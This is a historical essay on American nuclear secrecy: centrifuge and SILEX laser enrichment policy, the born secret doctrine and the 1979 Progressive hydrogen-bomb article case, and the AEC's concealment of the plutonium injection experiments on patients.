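Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge work in the Treaty of Almelo, which WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, dates to 4 March 1970. They wanted their own source of reactor fuel, because the AEC's plants supplied almost all the enriched uranium outside the communist countries. By 1973 their consortium, Urenco, was building three pilot plants, which it expected to run with more than 10,000 centrifuges by autumn 1974. At Capenhurst in England, centrifuges were already replacing old gaseous diffusion equipment.

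The American programme was not far behind then. Abajian and Fishman estimated that the United States, Europe and Japan were each spending about $20 million a year on centrifuge development. The AEC was building a pilot plant to open in fiscal year 1975, and some of its early machines had run continuously for more than eight years. Europe's pilot plants had about 0.5 per cent of the capacity of the American diffusion plants.

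The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997) records that DOE ended its centrifuge programme in 1985, when it chose a laser process, AVLIS, for future enrichment. By 1997 centrifuges were producing enriched uranium in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia, while the United States was still using gaseous diffusion. A group of American utilities was planning a plant in Louisiana with imported Urenco centrifuges. Under an agreement with the British, German and Dutch governments, the United States would protect the imported designs as Restricted Data.

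In July 1998 the government sold USEC, the corporation that had taken over its enrichment business. A year later the company suspended work on AVLIS. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the process worked and that USEC had spent about $100 million on it, but that the company did not expect returns high enough to justify the remaining risk and cost. The last big diffusion plant, at Paducah, Kentucky, closed in 2013. Centrus Energy, USEC's successor, began production at a centrifuge plant in late 2023. The company says it was the first American-owned enrichment plant using American technology to start up since 1954.

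### How much secrecy explains

In 1960 Wilhelm Groth, the leading West German centrifuge scientist, told AEC officials that state secrecy would discourage research and investment. During the 1960s, secrecy restricted who could work on centrifuges and kept out some companies that wanted to do the work. Secrecy also had an effect after 1971. Abajian and Fishman complained that the AEC still had not declassified precise cost data, which they called one factor in industry's delay in planning new plants.

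But the United States had neglected the centrifuge before it imposed the 1960 restrictions. In November 1954 a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recommended an orderly development programme. *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation*, an AEC staff report of April 1960, acknowledged that nobody had carried out the recommendation. According to Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), American officials had decided that centrifuges were not a viable alternative to their existing gaseous diffusion plants.

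Those plants had cost about $2 billion, and in 1960 they produced more than enough uranium. In a letter that February, also at the National Security Archive, the AEC said the main reason to develop centrifuges would be to maintain American leadership, since nobody was forecasting a need for more capacity. McCone hoped that cheap American reactor fuel would discourage other countries from entering the business, and it would have discouraged American companies too. When demand seemed likely to exceed supply, the AEC planned to spend $850 million on upgrading the old plants, enough to fund centrifuge research for more than forty years at the 1973 rate.

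The European experience is the best evidence against blaming classification alone. Urenco's governments also kept their centrifuges secret but still turned them into a business. They did not rely on American secrets, either. A Ford administration paper at the Ford Library states that the United States had never transferred classified enrichment technology to another country, apart from an early arrangement with Britain. Urenco's governments had a strong reason to build new plants and were willing to pay for them. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* argues that only the United States tried to hand enrichment to private companies, which are reluctant to build capacity that is expensive to shut down.

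The AEC's ban on private involvement also went further than classification required. The agency could have cleared General Electric's engineers in 1960, as it did in the 1970s. When it did let companies in, they still hesitated because they were unsure of the economics and of what the government would do next. American industry probably lost several years of experience in the 1960s because of secrecy and the government monopoly. The bigger losses came later, from the decisions to upgrade the old plants and to abandon centrifuges in 1985, and secrecy played little part in either.

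### Filters and medical isotopes

Enrichment secrets could also be useful to other industries. By 1997, commercial firms' staff with security clearances had examined the secret method for making gaseous diffusion barriers and judged that it had significant advantages for making inorganic membranes, which have many commercial uses. Some companies said they would consider running a classified factory if they could sell the products as unclassified. DOE's reviewers thought it would be difficult, if possible at all, for a buyer to work out the method from the finished product, and recommended allowing the arrangement with controls. The loss to industry from this secrecy is fairly well documented, though nobody estimated its size.

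There is much less evidence that secrecy harmed medicine and research, which use separated isotopes of many other elements. DOE left the scientific basis of separating those isotopes unclassified, and restricted laser methods only if they could easily be adapted to make bomb material. Even for uranium, the department did not classify new ideas and small experiments until there was enough evidence that a technique could produce material for at least one bomb in about a year. The reviewers said this policy promoted laboratory research with "major scientific benefits", and that officials had rarely needed to classify private work. They were defending their own department's policy, but no documented case of a delayed medical isotope contradicts them.

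### The SILEX decision

The Australian company Silex Systems began developing the SILEX process (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) in 1992. A laser makes only the molecules containing uranium-235 vibrate, so that equipment can separate them from the rest. In 1996, USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process.

In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the SILEX process as Restricted Data, although a private company had invented it. The Department of Energy's public notice, *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), did not identify the elements. Such notices were a recent safeguard. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that after criticism from public interest groups, DOE adopted a rule in 1998 that only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify private information,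 in writing and with a public announcement.

The owners kept the invention, but the government limited whom they could show it to. Only people with clearance could see the classified parts, and the Atomic Energy Act allowed such data to go abroad only under an intergovernmental agreement that Congress could review. This was awkward because the inventors were Australian and the developer was American. Even so, a DOE official described the decision as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They may have had little to lose, because enrichment companies want to keep their methods from competitors anyway. Because they consented, no court tested whether the government could constitutionally classify a private invention under the born secret doctrine.

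The SILEX decision was rare, though exactly how rare is uncertain. Steven Aftergood at first called it the only case of its kind, then published a correction. DOE's director of classification remembered at least one other, involving a laser process similar to AVLIS. A former director thought some of KMS Fusion's work in the early 1970s also counted. In 2021 Secrecy News still described the SILEX decision as the most recent.

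### Judging a secret process

Laser enrichment worries arms control experts for the same reason centrifuges worried the AEC. DOE's reviewers wrote in 1997 that some laser techniques could work in much smaller secret plants, which might be difficult to detect. To judge whether SILEX is one of these techniques, an outsider would need to know how much separation each pass achieves and how hard the equipment is to build. Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* reported that the process was hard to quantify because many details were classified or proprietary. J. L. Lyman of Los Alamos published an estimate in 2005, but it assumed an ideal laser and complete separation. The magazine concluded that SILEX might not be mature enough for practical use.

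In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved a SILEX laser enrichment plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, for a venture of General Electric and Hitachi. The Federation of American Scientists was among the groups that had argued against the technology because of its particular proliferation risks. New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches* disagreed, complaining that arms controllers seemed more upset by American progress than by an Iranian announcement about laser enrichment. Neither side could settle the argument with public data. Secrecy made the design harder to copy, but it also kept independent scientists from checking whether the plant was a good idea.

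The companies never built the commercial plant at Wilmington, and General Electric later left the business. The developer is now Global Laser Enrichment, which Silex Systems owns jointly with Cameco, a Canadian uranium company. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* quotes a Global Laser Enrichment executive saying the company was waiting for DOE to offer "meaningful funding". Lack of funding has been a more visible obstacle for SILEX than classification.

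On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed the company to build and operate a $1.76 billion laser enrichment plant next to the old gaseous diffusion site at Paducah. According to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026), the plant will start with 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left over from the diffusion plants, and Cameco will buy everything it produces. Residents and the Kentucky Resources Council had sued, mainly over the environmental review, but the case was dismissed. Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reports that the licence allows enrichment up to 8 per cent uranium-235. The company plans to begin production by the end of 2030 but has not made a final investment decision.

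## The Progressive case and information classified from birth

The owners of the SILEX laser process did not object when the government classified part of their invention, and KMS Fusion did its research on the AEC's terms. But in 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to withhold an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a court to enforce the born secret doctrine against people who had never had access to government secrets. It won an injunction but dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

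### Bethe and *Scientific American*

Officials had already censored a magazine article about the same weapon. Early in 1950 *Scientific American* began a four-part series on the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman had just decided to develop. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote the second part and urged the country to reconsider. The AEC saw the draft because Bethe had sent it to colleagues, and it telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after the presses had started.

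Alfred McCoy tells the story in a 2020 article for *Scientific American*. When Gerard Piel, the magazine's editor, asked what was wrong with the text, the AEC replied that any details could compromise national security. After a closed meeting, it allowed publication with what McCoy calls "ritual deletions". One of Piel's partners suggested burning the 3,000 copies already printed, and the AEC's security officers agreed. Piel worried that somebody at the AEC would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy and ruin his small magazine, so he called the *New York Times*, which reported the burning on its front page.

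*Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that the editors had not considered any of the deleted material secret, by their own account. Piel said some of it had already been published, according to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). The AEC still had a reason to object, because foreign scientists would learn from a statement by Bethe which published ideas were right. Around the same time, the AEC ordered its own scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb.

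Bethe's argument reached readers despite the deletions. *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) discussed the scientific, moral and political sides of the weapon in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that same April. The uncensored magazine text was later recovered through FOIA, as MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes.

The AEC had an obvious claim on what Bethe wrote, because he had learned about bombs inside the government's programme, but its claim on the writing of someone who had never worked in the programme was much less clear.

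### How the definition came to cover private ideas

The 1946 Act defined Restricted Data as "all data" on certain subjects, without mentioning who had produced it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about three people probably wrote the clause. Several other ways of controlling the bomb were under discussion that spring. Wellerstein notes in *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on his blog Restricted Data, that a plan published by the State Department relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) describes a manuscript by nine young physicists on the futility of scientific secrecy. The manuscript soon became a test of how free discussion could be.

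The fullest account of what happened to the clause is the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which includes a study by Richard Hewlett, DOE's chief historian. It records one piece of evidence that Congress might have meant to cover private work. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the senators drafting the bill that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop people from passing on military information "discovered or developed by private persons". But Congress never directly debated whether the new law should cover such information.

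In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include private research. He conceded that this reading was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt. The AEC passed his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which took no action.

For the next decade the question hardly arose, because companies that worked with nuclear secrets had contracts or access agreements that bound them to the AEC's rules. Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York bar still objected to the doctrine, telling the Joint Committee in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free", except for categories such as weapons that Congress chose to restrict. In 1956 a panel that had studied peaceful uses of atomic energy for the committee also recommended limiting the doctrine to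 weapons. The AEC's general manager disagreed, and the law did not change.

Private interest in the gas centrifuge forced the AEC to be more explicit. In 1961 it extended its access rules to companies doing their own centrifuge research, whether or not they wanted government data. In 1964 its staff drafted a regulation that applied the definition of Restricted Data to private citizens who had never taken part in the government's atomic work.

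The Justice Department was not convinced. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, one of its lawyers, argued that Congress would surely have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private ideas. Of the sections the AEC relied on, he said, one was a statement of policy that granted no power, another dealt with contractors and licensees, and a third protected data that people received through activities the Act authorized. The AEC's lawyer, Franklin Parks, admitted that these points had "substantial merit", but answered that Congress had written the law in 1946 to protect "the secret of the bomb" and that its sections should be read together with that purpose in mind.

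The Justice Department eventually accepted a version without criminal penalties, and the AEC published it for comment in 1967. The New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights and thought the regulation violated the First Amendment. The AEC revised the text, hesitated again in 1969, and never issued it. When laser fusion companies appeared, the AEC went back to negotiating contracts that involved no money but gave it legal control over their data. So the government knew long before it sued *The Progressive* that its own lawyers had doubted its authority.

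### Morland's article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons with little training in physics. Wilson reports that Morland pieced together his account of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, one of them by Edward Teller. Morland wanted to show that the secrecy around the weapon was an illusion that kept citizens out of the debate. His article used words and drawings to explain the principle that Teller and Ulam had found in 1951.

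On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent DOE a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. DOE officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They told the editors that publication would break the law and help other countries build hydrogen bombs, and they offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day.

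On 26 March, after reading a large number of affidavits, Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until a full trial. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* put the article's length at 3,350 words. According to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the injunction barred the defendants only from disclosing the parts that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data. The official who wanted the censorship could therefore decide how much of the article it covered.

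### The constitutional arguments

An order that stops publication before it happens is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court suggested a narrow exception for such things as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Two justices would have allowed a restraint only where publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

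*The Progressive* argued that the country was not at war and that the government's fears were conjecture. Its lawyers said that Morland had used information any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had or could get it. They also argued that the statute was too broad, because it banned people from communicating any data on a subject, regardless of its origin or availability, until an official declassified it. They said it was too vague as well, because ordinary citizens could not know what was Restricted Data and what the government had released.

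The government replied that some of the facts were public but that nobody had published a correct description of the design used in American weapons. It argued that collecting scattered facts could itself create a dangerous secret. Its lawyers told the court that it made no difference if Morland had worked out some of the design himself, because Congress had made such data "classified at birth" to give officials time to assess it before it spread.

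Bethe was the government's best witness, and Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, called his affidavit impressive. Bethe swore that the *Progressive* article described the essential design and operation of the hydrogen bomb, and that he did not believe scientists outside government programmes knew it. The defence also used Bethe's work. One of its experts, Theodore Postol, drew on the Bethe article that the AEC had censored in 1950.

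Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and move faster, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide and the country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled scientists. He cited the French physicists who worked on the chain reaction in the late 1930s. They overlooked a step that now seems elementary, and for about a year no other nuclear physicist noticed. In the same way, a simple idea about the hydrogen bomb might save a good deal of time for a country that had missed it.

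He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were history, the government had shown that publishing them would cause little more than embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war, and those killed would lose their free speech as well. He concluded that publishing the article was comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime.

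A serious weakness of this reasoning is that it compares how bad the two mistakes would be but gives much less attention to how likely each one is. On that basis a judge could suppress almost anything with a conceivable link to nuclear war. The troop ship analogy is also poor, because an enemy can sink a ship within days of learning its sailing date, whereas a country with Morland's article would still have needed years to build a bomb. Warren formally found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage, but his opinion mostly describes what it could do. The harm might well have been irreparable, but it's hard to see how it would have been immediate.

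The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do to non-proliferation and press freedom. Warren would have preferred a settlement and offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. The parties did not agree, and he signed the injunction the same day.

### How the case collapsed

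The defence asked Warren to lift his order, arguing that documents on weapon design were already public, such as the report that a visitor had found in the open section of the Los Alamos library in 1978. The government replied that reviewers had released them by mistake. Judges had accepted similar arguments before, ruling in 1978 that an earlier release did not oblige an agency to make further ones. Warren kept the injunction in place. He gave his reasons in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law.

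Meanwhile, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government itself had released secrets in the case. In the letter, they pointed to published sources on the hydrogen bomb. DOE classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen with an interest in nuclear weapons, then set out the bomb's design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The government obtained a court order against a student newspaper publisher in Berkeley, but in September 1979 another paper printed Hansen's letter and several more threatened to.

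The government then dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in November. The case ended without an appeal ruling on Warren's reasoning or a trial to test the experts' evidence.

### What the suit confirmed and what it cost

Before the suit, Morland's article was an amateur's reconstruction that foreign weapons designers had no particular reason to trust. The government gave them one when Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Jack Rosengren, a DOE consultant, also swore that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design in the American stockpile.

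DOE's security rules barred its weapons experts from confirming or denying such articles. In a 1975 case about a book containing intelligence secrets, a federal appeal court had observed that readers treat rumours with caution but believe an official who is in a position to know. Ray Kidder, the physicist who had started Livermore's laser fusion programme, was among the scientists who told the House committee that the affidavits were a serious breach of security. DOE maintained that Rosengren's affidavit was unclassified.

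The government would have had difficulty suing without confirming something, because a judge cannot ban an article as dangerous unless somebody tells him it is accurate. Even silence can reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

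The order kept Morland's article out of print for about six months, and the magazine ran up about $250,000 in legal costs. In a settlement in September 1980, the court released about 95 per cent of the secret papers, and Warren said the government would not prosecute anyone in the case. But he refused to remove his orders from the record and awarded no costs, so the defendants had to pay their own lawyers, as the House committee reported.

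The Livermore laboratory and DOE also took actions that could no longer have protected the secret. Livermore investigated one of its physicists, Hugh DeWitt, over classified information in an affidavit he had written for the defence, though DOE had reportedly declassified that information by then. DOE kept the Argonne letter classified until the day before a congressional hearing on the case in March 1980, long after newspapers had printed it.

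### The best case for the government

The government had a stronger case than its embarrassing defeat suggests. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, more than a quarter of a century after the first American test, so the design was evidently not easy to find or use. Bethe had opposed building the weapon, and officials had censored him, yet he thought that it contained a real secret. DOE also wanted to remove only the technical passages, and it offered to discuss them before going to court.

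Wellerstein told D'Agostino that it can be productive for officials to explain a danger to journalists who remain free to publish. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a persistent critic of secrecy, withheld material about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s for the same reason Lewis Strauss gave for caution. But officials often cannot explain why a fact is dangerous without revealing it, so journalists have to take much of the argument on trust.

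Hansen's letter is weaker evidence than it seems that the government was wrong about how hard the secret was to find, because Hansen wrote it after the lawsuit had revealed that Morland was broadly right. A stronger objection to the government's position is that Morland had little training and worked from interviews and public sources, while a country capable of building a hydrogen bomb could assign trained physicists to the question. The government had a good case for asking the magazine to cut some details. Its case for forcing the magazine to do so was much weaker, because the order could delay only one writer and required officials to vouch for the accuracy of his work.

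### The law in 2026

Congress has never amended the definition of Restricted Data to settle whether it covers private ideas. The Act still allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction, and still makes it a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. DOE officials told Congress in 1980 that merely possessing the data was not a crime. Although *The Progressive* had sent in its article, the law did not require private writers to submit drafts for clearance, so the government could enforce the doctrine only if it heard about an article in time.

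Inventors had less freedom, because by 1980 anyone who made an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to file a patent application or report the invention to DOE within six months. DOE could then have the patent office keep the invention secret. In 1979 DOE renewed 1,117 secrecy orders, 76 of them on privately owned applications, and orders of that kind lasted eleven years on average. This less publicized procedure restricted many more private ideas than the Progressive case did, and few inventors received compensation.

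No higher court has tested the doctrine, largely because companies signed contracts or consented, and the government abandoned the one suit on its way to an appeal court. The threat of using the law works best while nobody knows how a court would rule. In 1980 DOE still described the Act as an effective legal mechanism, though the Act had failed to stop publication. When Representative Paul McCloskey asked DOE's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was now worth more than the law itself, Fygi replied that this "may very well be true".

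A ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts, and the House committee thought the value of Warren's opinion as a precedent unclear. The MTSU encyclopedia therefore overstates the opinion's authority when it describes it as a continuing precedent for later classification decisions. The usual test is still the demanding one from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on applying the nuclear model to AI research, conclude that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A court might well find that a precise weapon design meets this test and that general physics does not, but a great deal of information falls between the two.

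DOE has rarely used its power over private information since it tightened its rules in 1998. In 2021, when the SILEX decision was still the latest case, Secrecy News called the policy "constitutionally questionable". A physicist who works out a weapon principle at home in 2026 is therefore in much the same legal position as Morland was. DOE would consider the idea already secret, but the physicist has no general duty to ask before publishing it, and only a new lawsuit would show whether the courts agree with DOE.

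## The plutonium injections and other human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, Manhattan Project doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body excretes it. Most of the patients probably never agreed to this. DOE had a plausible security reason for trying to stop Morland's article, but the AEC had a much weaker one for hiding the injections. The AEC's own files show that officials kept the experiments secret because they feared lawsuits and a public outcry.

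### Why the doctors wanted human data

In August 1944 a vial holding the entire Los Alamos supply of plutonium, 10 milligrams, burst in the face of a young chemist, Don Mastick, and he swallowed some of the plutonium. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped Mastick's stomach but could not measure how much remained in his body. As the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) recounts, everyone involved knew about the factory workers who had licked their brushes while painting watch dials with radium. Many of them later developed bone disease, and some bone cancer.

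Hempelmann and his colleagues wanted to estimate how much plutonium was in a worker's body from the amount in his urine and faeces. If the body excretes a known fraction of its plutonium each day, dividing the daily amount by that fraction gives the total. Moss and Eckhardt explain in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, a Los Alamos account, that animal tests could not supply the fraction because excretion rates differed between species by as much as a factor of five, so an estimate for a worker could be wrong by the same factor. The amounts excreted were also tiny. After three or four weeks, animals passed about 0.01 per cent of the plutonium a day in their urine. At that rate, a worker with a microgram in his body would pass a ten-billionth of a gram a day.

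By March 1945 urine tests suggested that some Los Alamos workers had about a microgram or more of plutonium in their bodies. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with one to ten micrograms, and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, forwarded the proposal with his "personal endorsement". The Nuclear Museum's *Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* dates the first injection to 10 April. Doctors injected one patient at Oak Ridge, eleven at the University of Rochester in New York, and three each at the Universities of Chicago and California.

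The experiments worked, and Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, used the results to build a formula that laboratories almost everywhere have applied to plutonium workers since 1950, with modifications. Critics of the injections have objected mostly to how the doctors treated the patients, and much less to the science.

### What the patients were told

The researchers did not expect the doses to cause immediate illness, and apparently none occurred. They worried about cancer ten or twenty years later, so they mostly chose patients who seemed likely to die sooner. Some of the diagnoses were wrong. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), seven of the 18 patients lived for more than ten years and five for more than twenty. Ebb Cade, the Oak Ridge patient, was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties. A physician who claimed to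 have injected him said that Cade had not consented.

What patients heard varied by hospital. An investigator in Chicago recalled telling them that the injection was not necessarily for their benefit but might help others, which ACHRE considered misleading because the patients had no chance of benefiting. According to a secondhand account, doctors in California compared the substance to others used to control growth processes. Two physicians there attested that one patient, Elmer Allen, had agreed after hearing that the procedure was experimental. At Rochester, all the evidence suggested that the patients knew nothing. Doctors there also injected six people with uranium to find the dose at which kidney damage began.

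In 1974 AEC investigators examined the 16 patient charts that still existed. Only one recorded any consent, and it belonged to the only patient injected after the AEC began to require written consent in April 1947.

Medical custom probably explains the lack of consent better than secrecy does. Physicians in the 1940s commonly experimented on patients without asking, and a 1946 letter about the California injections described them as normal for the hospital. Secrecy did make it harder to ask, because the word "plutonium" was classified during the war. But the injections continued into 1947, and a doctor could have asked permission to inject a radioactive substance without naming it. Secrecy mattered more afterwards, when the patients were still alive and could have learned what had happened to them.

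ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed any individual. Doctors found slight bone changes of unclear significance in at least two survivors and one exhumed body.

### The memoranda of 1947

In December 1946, just before the AEC took over from the Army, the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, Hymer Friedell, recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients. He saw nothing in it that the declassification guide protected. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes an AEC declassification officer's reply of 28 February 1947. The officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent, but the report did not mention any. The officer warned that without the right documents, the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit", and that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public.

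Major Brundage, the head of the AEC's medical division, agreed on 19 March that the legal aspects made release unwise. He added that outside laboratories could not get plutonium and so had no essential use for the report. On 31 March the AEC restricted the report again.

Colonel O. G. Haywood then turned this into a general policy. On 17 April he sent H. A. Fidler, an AEC declassification official at Oak Ridge, the memo that cited public opinion and possible lawsuits. He also told Fidler to raise the classification of three papers from "restricted" to "secret" and check whether any copies had already gone out, according to a transcription of the memo by the blogger Valtin (2012). Fidler's staff applied the order even to routine health checks on plant workers, until another colonel explained that it covered only substances that researchers had deliberately put into people.

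Scientists inside the system objected. In July Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, asked again about the Chicago report and one from California. She said the heads of Argonne's biology and health divisions did not think releasing them would harm the national interest. The AEC refused to release them because the researchers had experimented on people for reasons other than treatment. Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance officials continued to review medical research reports before release. In 1948 the insurance branch said one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though it did not predict that publication would unjustifiably damage the AEC.

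Security does not seem to have been these officials' main concern. The memos are mostly about lawyers and newspapers, and Friedell and the Argonne scientists would have been unlikely to overlook a security risk. ACHRE did acknowledge in its notes, however, that the officials may have equated bad publicity with a danger to national security.

In 1950 Langham and the Rochester doctors wrote a full report on the injections, and the AEC classified it "confidential" and limited its circulation. Some results appeared in scientific journals in the early 1950s without the patients' names. The public could not get the full report until 1971, even though the AEC had based its plutonium safety procedures on it.

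Outsiders therefore had little chance to check how the AEC protected its workers. In 1949 American, British and Canadian experts agreed that nobody should have more than 0.1 micrograms of plutonium in their body. Langham warned the AEC that this might add millions of dollars to the cost of new buildings at Los Alamos. The AEC settled on 0.5 micrograms at a meeting in January 1950 where nobody took minutes. The scientists had technical arguments for the higher limit, but they made them to one another in private. The limit was still in force in 1995.

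### A consent requirement that few people saw

In April 1947 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, responded to the injections by requiring that an experiment offer some hope of helping the patient, and that at least two doctors certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. In November he used the phrase "informed consent in writing". These were demanding standards for the time.

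The AEC also used Wilson's rules to decide what to keep secret. Its Medical Board of Review had set out the consent requirement, in secret, when officials asked which classified experiments they could release. Doctors had given 17 of the 18 plutonium injections before Wilson's letters, and all 17 broke both conditions, so the AEC kept them secret. A rule meant to protect patients helped conceal what had happened to earlier ones. Meanwhile, AEC officials said publicly that only national security justified secrecy.

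The AEC barely distributed the rules, even among its own researchers. From 1953 to 1957 Massachusetts General Hospital and the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory injected eleven dying patients with uranium, partly to set safety standards for workers. The researchers did not expect the injections to help the patients. Some were comatose. One was an unconscious trauma victim whom nobody ever identified, and his autopsy showed kidney damage from the uranium. William Sweet, one of the investigators, testified in 1995 that his practice had been to give patients all the information he had, but he cannot have informed that man.

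Publishing the 1947 rules widely might have stopped this, because doctors or relatives who had read them would have had grounds to object. It might also have made little difference, since physicians were used to deciding such things for their patients. Either way, the AEC could hardly expect researchers to follow a rule that most of them had probably never seen.

### Bones for the fallout studies

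In the 1950s the AEC wanted to know how much strontium-90 from bomb tests was entering people's bodies. Strontium-90 is radioactive, passes through food and settles in bone, especially in growing children. The study, Project Sunshine, was supposed to help determine how many atomic bombs countries could use "without endangering the human race", as the Houston Press quotes its researchers. The researchers had to burn human bones to ash to measure the strontium.

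The AEC set up a worldwide network to collect tissue from dead bodies without asking the next of kin. A New York Times report, *In 1950's U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995), describes the transcript of a secret meeting on 18 January 1955, where Commissioner Willard Libby complained of "great gaps" in the data. The files also showed that the commissioners knew their legal and ethical grounds were doubtful.

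People who collected the bones of stillborn infants used a cover story. ACHRE found that they did not regard it as active deceit because it was partly true. The Deseret News reported that officials similarly described their studies of fallout in animals' milk and people's urine downwind of the tests as "nutritional studies".

The tissue collection was one of the cases in which ACHRE found a public relations motive for secrecy but no clear security reason. The project did not physically hurt anyone, and it was meant to measure a danger to the public. But grieving families did not get to decide whether to allow it, and the secrecy hid a study of a risk that the public was already arguing about.

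### How the story came out

The AEC deceived patients and their families again after most of the secrecy had ended. Argonne National Laboratory learned of the 18 cases in December 1972. By the following autumn it knew of four patients who were still alive, and it had exhumed a body for study. Officials did not tell two of the survivors why Argonne wanted to examine them. They falsely told Elmer Allen's doctor and the families of dead patients that the studies concerned past medical treatment. The lies cannot have protected a military secret, because the AEC had already made Langham's report available on request. ACHRE inferred that officials would have had no need to lie if the patients had agreed to the original experiment.

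The AEC's commissioners ordered an inquiry in 1974, and surviving patients finally learned that year that they had received plutonium. A newsletter reported the injections in 1976. In 1981 the magazine *Mother Jones* investigated radiation experiments on cancer patients at Oak Ridge, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on the experiments.

In 1986 another House subcommittee, under Representative Edward Markey, published its staff's report on 31 experiments involving about 695 people. Many had taken part willingly, but the researchers had also used prisoners, the elderly and the dying. Between 1963 and 1971, researchers X-rayed the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington, who had to agree to vasectomies afterwards. The government planned medical follow-up for them but dropped it in 1976 at the request of a federal prosecutor, because some had sued. The fear of lawsuits now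 affected patients' care as well as their access to information. Markey's staff urged DOE to find the people in all the experiments, follow their health and compensate them.

The experiments became a national scandal only after Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified five of the 18 plutonium patients and told the stories of three of them in 1993. She filed several FOIA requests during her research, and her series won a Pulitzer Prize. According to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, she confirmed what congressional hearings had already found but also identified subjects by name. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary publicly questioned the ethics of the experiments, and President Clinton created ACHRE in January 1994.

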